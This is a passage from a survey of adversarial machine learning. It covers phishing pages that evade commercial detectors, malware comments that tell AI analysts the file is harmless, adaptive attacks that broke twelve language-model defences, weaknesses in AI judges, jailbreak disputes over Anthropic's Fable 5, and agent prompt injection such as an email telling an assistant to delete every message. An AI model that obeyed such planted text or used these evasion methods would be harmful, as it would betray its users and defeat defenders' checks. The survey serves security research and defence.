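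Radiya-Dixit and colleagues think only legislation can protect people from unwanted face recognition. Glaze's developers reply that laws can take years and may come too late for artists. Wenger defended Fawkes on similar grounds, telling MIT Technology Review that there will always be a gap between what the law allows and what people want. A cloak may still stop a careless forger or a company with an old model, but its makers cannot say how long that protection will last. Fawkes remained available years after the 2021 study, and BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* recommended it to readers worried about companies collecting their photographs.

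## Phishing and malware detectors in use

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks described so far, but criminals attack phishing and malware detectors every day. A phishing page imitates a well-known company's website to steal passwords or card numbers, and some security companies use image classifiers to recognise the imitations. Researchers can use the security companies' records to check whether real attackers resemble the ones in research papers.

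In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for adversarial examples outside the laboratory. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two reports for the term "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". An attack that nobody noticed would not be in such a database, so they also examined the logs of a commercial phishing detector.

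### Phishing pages that confused a commercial detector

The detector takes a screenshot of a web page and runs several image classifiers on it, each for a different task, such as recognising logos or finding login forms. It combines their results into a score, then blocks the page, allows it, or sends it to human analysts if the score is uncertain.

In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages, and 9,174 of them got uncertain scores. Two of the researchers went through the screenshots until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples, which took about 4,600 screenshots. The rest were simply unlike anything in the training data, for instance because a company had a new logo. The 100 pages used these tricks:

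| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several overlapping forms, or a grid of forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" wording | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to more than 100 because some pages combined tricks. Many of the tricks stop software from reading the company's name, which phishers have done for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues thought it unlikely that any of the pages came from gradient calculations, but conceded that only the attackers could say for certain. In their slides for a 2023 talk, they asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

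The choice of pages also favoured the paper's conclusion. A phishing page designed to get a confident "legitimate" score, the kind of attack Biggio and Roli had recommended, would never reach the analysts if it succeeded. The logs therefore show that simple tricks are common and partly effective, but they cannot rule out more sophisticated attacks.

A phishing page that gets an uncertain score from a detector may not trick anyone into giving up a password. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, showed real phishing pages to 126 people without telling them that the study was about phishing. The pages had reached users because a security company's detector had scored them too low for automatic blocking. Most of the pages the company supplied were crude. Participants easily recognised some of the pages they saw, but others fooled most participants,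 including IT experts. The study shows that some pages can get past both a detector and a person, but it did not measure how many of the pages' real visitors were fooled.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* reports that phishers use simple tricks, such as removing logos or imitating harmless ones, and also attack the chain of models directly.

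### Systems with several layers

A detector in use is seldom a single model. Apruzzese and colleagues, whose team included a Meta employee, describe four layers that a spammer on Facebook has to get past:

1. The automation layer looks for actions by programs instead of people.
2. The access layer looks for fake or stolen accounts.
3. The activity layer looks for behaviour unlike that of ordinary users.
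4. The application layer examines the content itself, often with the kind of neural network that researchers attack.

The first layer would probably block a program that sends thousands of slightly different pictures to learn how the last layer responds. Blocked spammers usually can't tell which layer stopped them, and the same post may get different responses at different times. Lowd and Meek's spammer, who could send test messages and see which ones arrived, had a much easier task.

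More layers also give an attacker more to exploit. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attack on the step that resizes a picture before classification. Resizing changed what the picture showed, and the model labelled the resized version correctly. In another experiment, self-driving cars stopped for flat images of people. The cars were designed to stop for anything shaped like a person, so the attack succeeded without causing an error.

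The number of queries is a poor measure of the effort and expertise an attack takes. In a 2021 contest, teams altered the code of ten phishing pages, without changing how the pages looked, to try to get them past seven detectors. Four teams got every page past every detector. The winners, two specialists from the security company Kaspersky, used 320 queries but took until the last of the contest's 42 days, partly because they were waiting to see what others did. One person working alone finished on day 12 with 608 queries. The fourth-placed team made 9,982 queries, but these were automated and probably took little human effort.

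Apruzzese and colleagues then compared these cases with published research. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Of these 88, 89% considered only neural networks, 63% used images, and only 5% covered malware, phishing or network intrusion. One in five tested a real system. More than a quarter did not mention costs. Only three gave a cost in money, and none of the three included the attacker's labour.

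The papers also used the same terms for different attackers. One team's "grey-box" attacker knew as much as another team's "white-box" attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend dropping these terms and stating what the attacker knows about each part of the system.

### Small changes and a real attacker's options

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, had already argued that most work on image defences did not address a real security problem. Their co-author Goodfellow had helped to start that work with his fast gradient sign method. They listed five kinds of limit on an attacker and looked for a realistic example of each.

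| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody can see | None found |
| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match |
| Anything that does not look suspicious | A disguise worn past security guards |
| Anything with the necessary content | Spam or working malware |
| Anything at all | A fake face held up to a stolen phone |

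More than fifty papers had given the attacker a random test image and a small perturbation budget, rules closest to the first row. In the boxing example, viewers want to see the match and will accept a cropped or reframed picture, so the pirate has no reason to hide the changes.

The papers often used the example of a stop sign subtly altered to make a self-driving car crash. Gilmer and colleagues replied that an attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it. Either attack works in any light and from any angle, and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also fall over in the wind, so the car has to cope with a missing sign anyway.

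Distance measures are a poor guide even to which changes people can see. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, but it changes so many pixel values that most pictures end up far beyond any distance limit usually set for attacks.

The following year, Carlini and colleagues defended testing models with small perturbation budgets. Their argument justifies using such tests to expose a weak model, but not treating a pass as evidence of security, because a classifier that withstands changes of 8 brightness steps may still fail when a phisher crops the logo.

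Gilmer and colleagues also considered whether the attacker or the defender moves first. In most image research, a defence must withstand every future attack, but spam and malware defenders can collect new attacks and retrain. The phishing detector's owner did this by using the analysts' decisions to improve the system. However, retraining helps only against attacks that somebody has noticed, and it does not protect the first victims.

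### What practitioners report

Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed 28 organisations about how they protect their models. None were start-ups, and 22 were in fields where security is especially important, such as finance, health care and government. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), another interview study, summarises the result as a lack of skills among most of the engineers and security staff. It also cites a study of 72 practitioners, which found that they knew little about threats to machine learning because their employers put working products first.

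Some practitioners know about adversarial examples and still give them low priority. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who wrote in 2022 that the expensive part for a criminal is building a tool that produces many different attacks that share no obvious feature, not calculating an adversarial example. Berlin also asked why Sophos should prioritise adversarial examples when so many attacks of more common kinds already got past detectors.

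For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could do with their systems. Only 4.1% gave outsiders the access to both model and inputs that a white-box evasion attack needs. The conditions for a black-box attack existed in 34.6% of cases. The researchers also compared the number of queries outsiders could make with the number that 11 published black-box attacks needed.

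| Queries | Respondents who allowed this many | Attacks that needed this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| No limit | 15.6% | 0 |

The other 19.1% did not answer. Grosse and colleagues point out that most of the attacks need a number of queries in the range that respondents rarely reported, but an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows a million. About 24% of respondents allowed at least 1,000 queries, which is enough for ten of the 11 attacks. They made up more than half of the respondents who allowed any queries.

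The survey found a similar mismatch for poisoning. In 13 of 16 papers, the attacker altered 10% to 30% of the training data. Fewer than about 11% of respondents took that share of their data from public sources, and the largest group took none. Still, nearly half started from a model someone else had trained, which gives an attacker another route of attack.

The survey relies on respondents' descriptions of their own systems, and the researchers recruited many respondents through social media and personal contacts. It still supports the claims that most systems give outsiders less access than researchers assume and that a sizeable minority give them all the access a published attack requires.

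### The case against all-powerful attackers

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that researchers have held back the development of defences by assuming that the attacker knows almost everything and can query the model without limit, while the defender must protect a single model with no help from the rest of the system. All 31 evasion defences in a widely used software library either change the model or filter its inputs, and none monitors for suspicious users.

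Eykholt and colleagues' main example is a 2023 attack on a hospital system for detecting improper access to patient records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who makes extra requests to disguise the one that matters. The attack's designers assumed that the attacker could see the detection model's parameters. Even in the partial-knowledge version, the attacker needed to know about 30% of a week's access log, or nearly 25,000 requests. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140. Eykholt and colleagues add that with help from someone in the IT department, the attacker could bypass the detector altogether.

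They also examined four cases from a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

| Target | Who acted | How they got access | Confirmed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI's face recognition | Security researchers | A badly configured server exposed source code and passwords | They found the leak, which could have enabled an attack |
| Proofpoint's spam filter | Security researchers | The filter's scores appeared in email headers | They trained a copy and used it to evade the filter |
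| Kaspersky's malware detector | Kaspersky's own researchers | The service answered unlimited queries | They trained a copy and used it to evade the detector |
| Face recognition in China's tax system | Criminals | A modified phone fed images directly to the app | They created false identities and issued fake invoices |

The tax fraud was the only confirmed success by criminals, who used deepfakes and repeated attempts rather than small perturbations. Eykholt and colleagues see a pattern in which the attacker first finds a way to query the model without limit or to obtain it. They argue that ordinary security measures could stop the attacker at that stage.

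Blacklight is a monitor that raises an alarm when a new query closely resembles a recent one. In tests on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, all 100 attacks eventually succeeded without the monitor. When it was used, seven of 100 PGD attacks and 13 of 100 attempts with the gradient-free Square Attack succeeded before the alarm.

The attacker could hide by sending unrelated pictures between the steps of the attack. PGD succeeded 25% of the time with 35 rounds of unrelated pictures between steps, and nearly always with longer gaps. But the attacker has to guess how far back the monitor checks, since too short a gap triggers the alarm and an unnecessarily long one wastes time and money.

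The PGD result provides little evidence about a true white-box attacker, who could run the whole search on a private copy of the model and send only the finished image. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, a 2023 paper, had also disputed the security of such monitors, including Blacklight, against attackers who have no copy. Eykholt and colleagues accept that monitoring won't stop every attacker, but value the time it gives the defender to respond.

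*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) makes an economic case. Whether a robust model is worth the extra training depends on how often attacks happen and how much the lost accuracy costs. Compare Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, with its accuracy of 87.3% on ordinary images and 45.8% on attacked ones, with a normal network that scores 95.2% and zero. If a share *a* of all images is attacked, the two are equally accurate when

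95.2 × (1 − a) = 87.3 × (1 − a) + 45.8 × a,

which gives a ≈ 15%. Below that rate, the normal network makes fewer mistakes. But if a mistake on an attacked image costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, the robust network is already the better choice when attackers alter about one image in 600.

The case against resource-intensive defences is strongest where attackers have little access. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies this argument to systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders cannot normally query these systems, and the features of network traffic depend on one another, so an attacker cannot adjust each one freely. The paper repeats Apruzzese and colleagues' finding of no concrete evidence that real intruders have used gradients.

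### Why worst-case tests still matter

That evidence is lacking because phishers who can get past a detector by blurring a logo have no reason to do anything harder. If the detector's owner fixes that weakness, some of them will look for the next easiest method, and no one can tell from past attacks how well the detector would withstand it.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used gradients to choose which parts of a file to change. It answers the objection that real attackers do not do this by noting that they could find the same weakness by trying random changes and keeping the best, though the search would be slower.

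Secrecy is also less dependable than the critics' argument requires. The Clearview and Proofpoint cases illustrate Kerckhoffs's point that any secret may leak, and Proofpoint had been sending out its scores with its customers' email. Draganovic and colleagues mention that researchers cracked Google's phishing-page filter in 2016. *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (2023) notes that the detector in Google's Chrome browser reports millions of phishing attacks a week and has billions of users, which gives attackers a strong reason to study it. Once one attacker finds a method, others can easily copy it.

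Much of the dispute comes from using one test for two purposes. A company deciding what to fix this month should look at what attackers are doing now, and for phishing that means blurred and missing logos. A designer who claims that a defence is secure has to show that it withstands attackers who have studied it. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this distinction and consider it appropriate for researchers to assume attackers with perfect knowledge. Eykholt and colleagues' stronger point is that the test should cover the whole system, including its monitoring and access controls. This is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle if the test assumes that the attacker also knows about those measures.

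### Malware with messages for AI analysts

Since 2025, some malware authors have targeted the AI tools that defenders use. Analysts often extract the text from a suspicious file and ask a language model what the file does or whether it is malicious. A malware author can add sentences to the file that are meant for that model. This is a form of prompt injection, in which text planted in material that a language model reads makes the model act against its user.

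*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), a report from Cisco's security research group Talos, traces the technique through 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest, FRUITSHELL, is a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. A comment at the top, addressed to AI tools, describes the script as harmless and as only generating prime numbers. The script contains no such code, and the comment has no effect when the script runs. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four different sources.

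The samples are confirmed attempts, but the evidence of success is weaker because it comes from tests. The best techniques changed the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. That figure does not show how often such text has got malware past a company's defences.

These attackers acted much as Apruzzese and colleagues would have predicted, since copying a comment takes almost no effort and requires no knowledge of the model. But they also began to target language models soon after defenders started using them, which supports testing a defence before attackers take an interest in it.

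Fetterman notes that the messages must be in plain text for a model to read them, so defenders can always search for them. A search for the FRUITSHELL comment would find all nine copies, but an author can quickly reword it. Fetterman therefore mainly recommends building analysis tools that treat any text inside a file as evidence and never as an instruction.

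## Twelve defences for language models, 2025

The many proposed defences for language models include telling the model to treat a file's text only as evidence. Some target jailbreaks by the user, and others target prompt injections by a third party. By 2025 many designers were reporting that almost no attacks succeeded.

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve defences for language models. The 14 researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, and included Carlini and Tramèr, who had broken many image defences. The team got past all twelve, and against most of them its attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

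### Old attacks and small budgets

Most designers had tested their defences either with a fixed list of old attacks or with a general-purpose attack program that they ran with little computing time and did not adapt to the defence. Nasr and colleagues thought this testing was worse than the practice in image research ten years earlier.

A fixed list of attacks is a particularly poor test when designers build their defences from known attacks. AgentDojo, a popular set of simulated office and travel tasks for AI assistants, includes only static attacks. A designer can train a model on texts similar to these attacks and get an excellent score, but that score is weak evidence that the model will resist new ones.

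Designers had some excuse for these shortcuts, because automated attacks work less well on text than on images. In image research, a short program that follows the gradient finds better attacks than any person could. Text is harder to search because an attacker can only replace a word, not change it slightly, and one replacement may alter the model's behaviour completely. People working by trial and error often find better attacks on text than gradient methods do. The best-known of these methods, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), searches for a string that makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing. It usually takes 500 steps and tries 512 candidates at each, so it needs 256,000 queries to choose a string of 20 tokens (words or parts of words).

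### Four kinds of search

Nasr and colleagues' attacks all repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores them by how the defended model responds, keeps the most promising and uses them to decide what to try next. The researchers used four versions:

- **Gradient search** uses the model's internal calculations to choose which tokens to replace. The researchers considered it unreliable and tried it on only one defence.
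- **Reinforcement learning** trains a language model to be the attacker. It reads how the defence works, then makes five attempts per session, seeing the response and a score each time. After 32 sessions on each example, the training algorithm makes the more successful kinds of attempt more likely.
- **Evolutionary search** has one language model rewrite earlier attempts while another rates the results from 1 to 10. The program keeps a varied collection of the best texts and stops after 800 queries.
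- **Human attackers** took part in an online contest with more than 500 entrants and $20,000 in prizes.

The automated attacks need different levels of access to the model. Gradient search needs white-box access. The reinforcement-learning attack used the model's numerical scores. The evolutionary search relied mainly on the model's text output, but it also received the confidence scores of any detector it had to evade.

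They assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how much computation it takes to break it. In their view, a defence that fails after a day's work on a cluster of processors is not secure in the way a good cipher is.

### Results by type of defence

Three of the defences add instructions to the model's prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds wording optimised against known jailbreaks. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against RPO 98% of the time. Against the other two, Nasr and colleagues measured attack success rates as low as 1% with AgentDojo's static attacks and above 95% with evolutionary search.

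The 1% success rate of static attacks against Spotlighting is due mostly to the model it was used with, MetaSecAlign, whose designers had already trained it to resist injected instructions. Without Spotlighting's added instructions, static attacks succeeded against that model only 5% of the time. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting reduced the success rate of static attacks only from 30% to 28%.

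MetaSecAlign is one of three defences that train the model on examples of attacks. Its designers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, and evolutionary search raised this to 96%. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded every time against the other two, StruQ and Circuit Breakers. Adversarial training on images had failed in the same way when designers trained against weak or fixed attacks instead of computing new ones at every step.

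Four more defences are filters, separate models that check text for signs of an attack. Like the image detectors of 2017, they failed when the attacker tried to fool the filter and the main model together. Many successful injections looked like routine office messages, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block many real messages.

The last two defences rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel instructs a second model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and raises an alarm if the model fails to repeat it. The original evaluation reported almost no missed attacks, even against some adaptive ones. The reinforcement-learning attack got past the check every time and made the main model perform the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy.

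MELON runs the assistant twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the assistant takes the same action both times, planted text probably caused it. On the Llama 3.3 model, evolutionary search beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker did not know about the second run, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how the defence worked. Keeping the design secret would therefore have made attacks less successful, but most would still have worked.

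The table shows results on AgentDojo for seven of the defences. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Defence | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Evolutionary search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Evolutionary search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
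| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but the assistant then completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Nasr and colleagues still see some value in filters, which can stop careless attackers.

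OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack than Gemini, with or without a defence. The researchers believe a larger budget would break it too, but they did not test this. They also conclude that prompting defences add no robustness, which doesn't fit the drop from 75% to 47% with Spotlighting on this model. The drop could be partly chance, because they ran the search only once per scenario and its results vary a lot between runs.

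### Limits of the re-test

The twelve success rates cannot be used to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues mostly followed each original paper's own test, so the defences faced different tasks, and they chose whichever attack seemed most likely to work on each defence. The 98% rate against RPO and the 71% rate against PIGuard therefore measure different things. The AgentDojo results also come from only 80 scenarios.

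The assumption of large computing resources matters less than it might seem for the evolutionary search, because its successful attacks needed a median of between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the defence and the model. Many real systems would allow that many. But each query took much more computation than one in an image attack, because a language model reasoned at length before writing each new attempt.

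The researchers also left out defences built into the system around the model, such as those that commit the assistant to a plan before it reads any untrusted text. By design, these defences would have blocked the researchers' attacks in most of the chosen scenarios.

### Why these tests are harder than image tests

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that careful testing would be difficult even if every designer tried. A jailbreak succeeds if the answer is harmful, but nobody has a formal definition of harm. Early studies searched the answer for certain phrases. People also have trouble judging answers, since someone without expertise can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

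Language-model tests also have no equivalent of the perturbation budget. Image researchers needed one because a large change to a picture can change its correct label. Instructions for a weapon are harmful whatever the user typed to get them, so researchers usually let the attacker type anything. Some let the attacker retrain the model. Defences are hard to compare without a standard limit like 8/255. It is also unclear which attacks should count. A user who pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it gets harmful output, but this reveals no new weakness.

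Companies run many of the most important models on their own servers and update them without notice, often to block a newly reported attack. Another team may then be unable to repeat an experiment or tell which version of the model the first team tested. In 2020 Dhillon and Carlini found the error in the re-test of an image defence by running the original code. Researchers cannot do this when a company keeps its code private and changes the model.

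A defence can make a model less useful, and this loss is also harder to measure for language models. A model that refuses every request is perfectly safe but useless. Accuracy on ordinary pictures would reveal such a problem in an image classifier, but no single test covers everything people do with a chatbot.

### When the judge makes the same mistakes as the defence

Rando and colleagues describe three problems with the usual practice of having another language model judge the answers. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it contains nothing harmful. An attack may fool the judge as well as the model, so that a harmful answer counts as harmless. A judge and a defence can also share blind spots.

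Suppose 1,000 attacks produce 100 harmful answers, of which the judge detects 80. If a designer uses the same judge as an output filter, it blocks those 80 and lets the other 20 through. The judge misses the same 20 when it scores the defended system, so the measured success rate is 0%, although the true rate is 2%. A different filter that lets through only ten harmful answers, all of which the judge detects, would score 1% and look worse.

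Automated attacks also exploit scoring errors. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ with a reinforcement-learning program, it earned a high score by repeating a string many times. This worked because language models tend to continue repeated text, so the score did not measure the strength of the defence. The automatic check for success in the researchers' contest also made mistakes, so human judges ruled on appeals.

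Another precaution is to use several judges. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested two of Anthropic's models with 7,826 harmful requests and had three AI judges vote on every apparent success. If each judge gets 10% of answers wrong, the majority gets only 2.8% wrong when their mistakes are independent, but still 10% when all three make the same mistakes. A vote is most useful when the judges are very different from one another and from any filter in the defence.

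### Is the field making progress?

Rando and colleagues discuss several objections to their pessimism. Some researchers think the problems look harder only because the field has moved from toy problems to real ones. The field could have set an artificial limit for text, such as a maximum number of added words, but largely chose not to.

Others argue that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because a chatbot can refuse in every context to explain how to build explosives, whereas an image classifier must output "guacamole" for guacamole but never for a cat. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a forbidden question into harmless-looking parts.

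A more practical argument is that several layers of protection may make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues accept that such systems protect users, but warn that their complexity and secrecy also keep outsiders from testing them properly.

The remaining objection is that newer models are harder to attack, and figures from 2026 support it. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that the number of previously known jailbreaks the security company 0DIN could still use fell from 130 on Claude Opus 4.7 to 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Claude Fable 5. However, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing it.

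But old jailbreaks are a static test. The red-team study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, which Franco (2026) extended to Fable 5.1, found that fixed ways of disguising a request had almost stopped working. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's answers. Rando and colleagues had drawn this distinction in 2025, when they accepted that models might be improving against typical attacks but saw hardly any improvement against the worst ones.

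They recommend that each paper state whether it aims to expose a real danger or to advance scientific understanding. A convincing demonstration is enough to expose a danger, even without an exact definition of harm. For advancing scientific understanding, they prefer small, formally defined problems on which researchers can measure progress.

### An adaptive test in a 2026 defence paper

Some designers now attack their own defences adaptively. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) broke the JBShield defence and then proposed a new one. JBShield examines a language model's internal values for two signals, one typical of harmful requests and the other of jailbreaks. It flags a prompt only if both signals exceed their thresholds, so an attacker needs to keep only one of them from doing so.

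JBShield's designers had reported an attack success rate of 0% in some settings, including for a version of GCG they had modified to weaken the harmfulness signal and strengthen the jailbreak signal. Strengthening the jailbreak signal does not help an attacker avoid detection. Derya and Sunar's attack instead kept the harmfulness signal low and suppressed the internal pattern that leads the model to refuse. It succeeded 46.2% of the time on average over five configurations, and 53.4% in the best one. The original test was adaptive but had the wrong goal, as did the test of one of the thirteen image defences re-tested in 2020.

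Their own defence measures the refusal pattern at several points in the model's calculation and combines the results into a fingerprint of 15 numbers. It flags any prompt whose fingerprint is far from those of both ordinary harmless and ordinary harmful requests. An attacker has to suppress the refusal pattern to get an answer, but doing so makes the fingerprint unusual. Derya and Sunar attacked this defence with full knowledge of how it works. Their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation.

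This is a much better test than a list of old prompts, but the designers ran it themselves, and tests run by designers had missed the weaknesses of many image defences. Derya and Sunar also mention that other researchers have fooled similar detectors that used thousands of internal values, so they do not claim that a larger fingerprint would by itself be safer.

### What contests and bounties can show

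People in the contest found attacks that Nasr and colleagues' programs missed. There were 40 challenges, and entrants could watch the assistant's reasoning and actions as it processed their text. Shorter successful texts scored higher, which gave entrants a reason to keep going after their first success. Each challenge was beaten by at least one entrant.

The researchers had also run their evolutionary search on 29 of the same scenarios, and it succeeded in 69% of them. The entrants together succeeded in all 29, but up to several hundred of them attempted each scenario, while the search ran only once on each. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two had lower success rates than the search.

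Counting individual submissions gives very different results. With MELON protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of successful submissions rounds to 0.0%, although at least one succeeded. In another challenge, 9.3% of submissions worked against an undefended model and 23.8% worked when PromptGuard protected it, though the filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. These rates are weak evidence about a defence because entrants varied greatly in skill and effort, and some may have submitted the same text many times.

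Entrants did not know which defence they faced, or whether there was one. Nasr and colleagues recommend that future contests give entrants full details of any defence, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle.

A contest that nobody wins is hard to interpret, because the result depends on who took part, how long they tried and what they knew. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, cites a test of Anthropic's safeguards in which nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works for many kinds of request, in 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours. Attackers learn from one another and develop new methods, so the attempts were not independent random trials. If they had been, the result would put the chance of success per attempt below about 0.0015%, with 95% confidence.

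In February 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Two months later, according to CNAS, the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. This does not contradict Anthropic's result, because GPT-5.5 is a different company's model, but it shows that the number of hours of testing means little without knowing who did the testing.

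Expert testers can also provide more than a pass or fail result. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers found a universal jailbreak that led the company to rework its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack.

### No jailbreak or no universal jailbreak?

In June 2026 the difference between these two claims became a political issue. On 9 June, Anthropic released one new model in two forms, described in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A few trusted organisations received Mythos 5, which has some safeguards removed. The public received Fable 5, whose classifiers detect risky requests and send them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) called breaking the cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". SecurityWeek reported that an outside bounty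 programme had run for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak.

Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

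Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction "was bypassed within days". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the finding "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said that no tester had found a universal one. Both could be right, because Anthropic had never claimed that nobody could jailbreak the model, a claim that one successful prompt would refute. It had said that perfect resistance was probably impossible and that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

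The narrower claim is harder to refute, partly because "universal" has no exact meaning. CNAS uses it for added text that works on many requests, perhaps in unrelated subjects, rather than only one or a few. Anthropic's statement used it for a method that unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. Neither gives a number. CNAS also reports, citing the system card, that UK AISI had developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic evidently did not count this as universal.

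A narrow jailbreak can still be dangerous, since a criminal with one aim needs only a jailbreak that serves it. The dispute therefore also depended on what Amazon's researchers had obtained. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unlock requests the company blocks only as a precaution, from narrow but harmful ones and universal ones. It classes Amazon's finding as minor, because several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit code.

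That comparison is relevant evidence, but it comes from a company with a strong interest in the result. The government took the finding more seriously. CNAS quotes the administration describing the source as a "highly credible trusted partner", and a Tom's Hardware headline reads *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*.

Even identifying which model had answered could be difficult. After a researcher published apparent jailbreaks of Fable 5, Eduard Kovacs reported Anthropic's response in SecurityWeek: some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5, and the others contained only general information that was already public.

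The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also stopped more harmless programming requests than before. The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it is a static test result. Anthropic also reported that the US government's testing centre, CAISI, had examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong.

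Anthropic then published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks, from 0 to 4, and invited outside researchers to report new ones. The scale has four parts: how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic illustrates the first part with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw before then would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

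When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it reported that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak", the highest level on the scale. This differs from its claim in June. A universal jailbreak that a trusted tester found and kept confidential would score zero for how easily others could find it, so it might not count as critical.

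## Prompt injection against AI agents

Unlike a jailbreak, which the user carries out, a prompt injection works against a user who has done nothing wrong. The harm depends on what the model can do. A chatbot may give a bad answer, but an agent, a model connected to tools such as a mailbox or bank account, can send the user's documents to a stranger.

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", imagined an assistant that manages its owner's email. A stranger sends the owner an email that addresses the assistant by name and tells it to delete every message. To do this, the stranger needs only the owner's email address.

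### Developer, user and third party

An agent reads text from three sources. The developer writes its standing instructions and chooses its tools, the user gives it a task, and third parties write the emails, web pages and files that the tools fetch. Any of these third parties may be the attacker. The attacker can usually alter only a small part of what the agent reads, such as one email, but can write anything there. The attacker may or may not know the user's name or which model and tools the agent uses.

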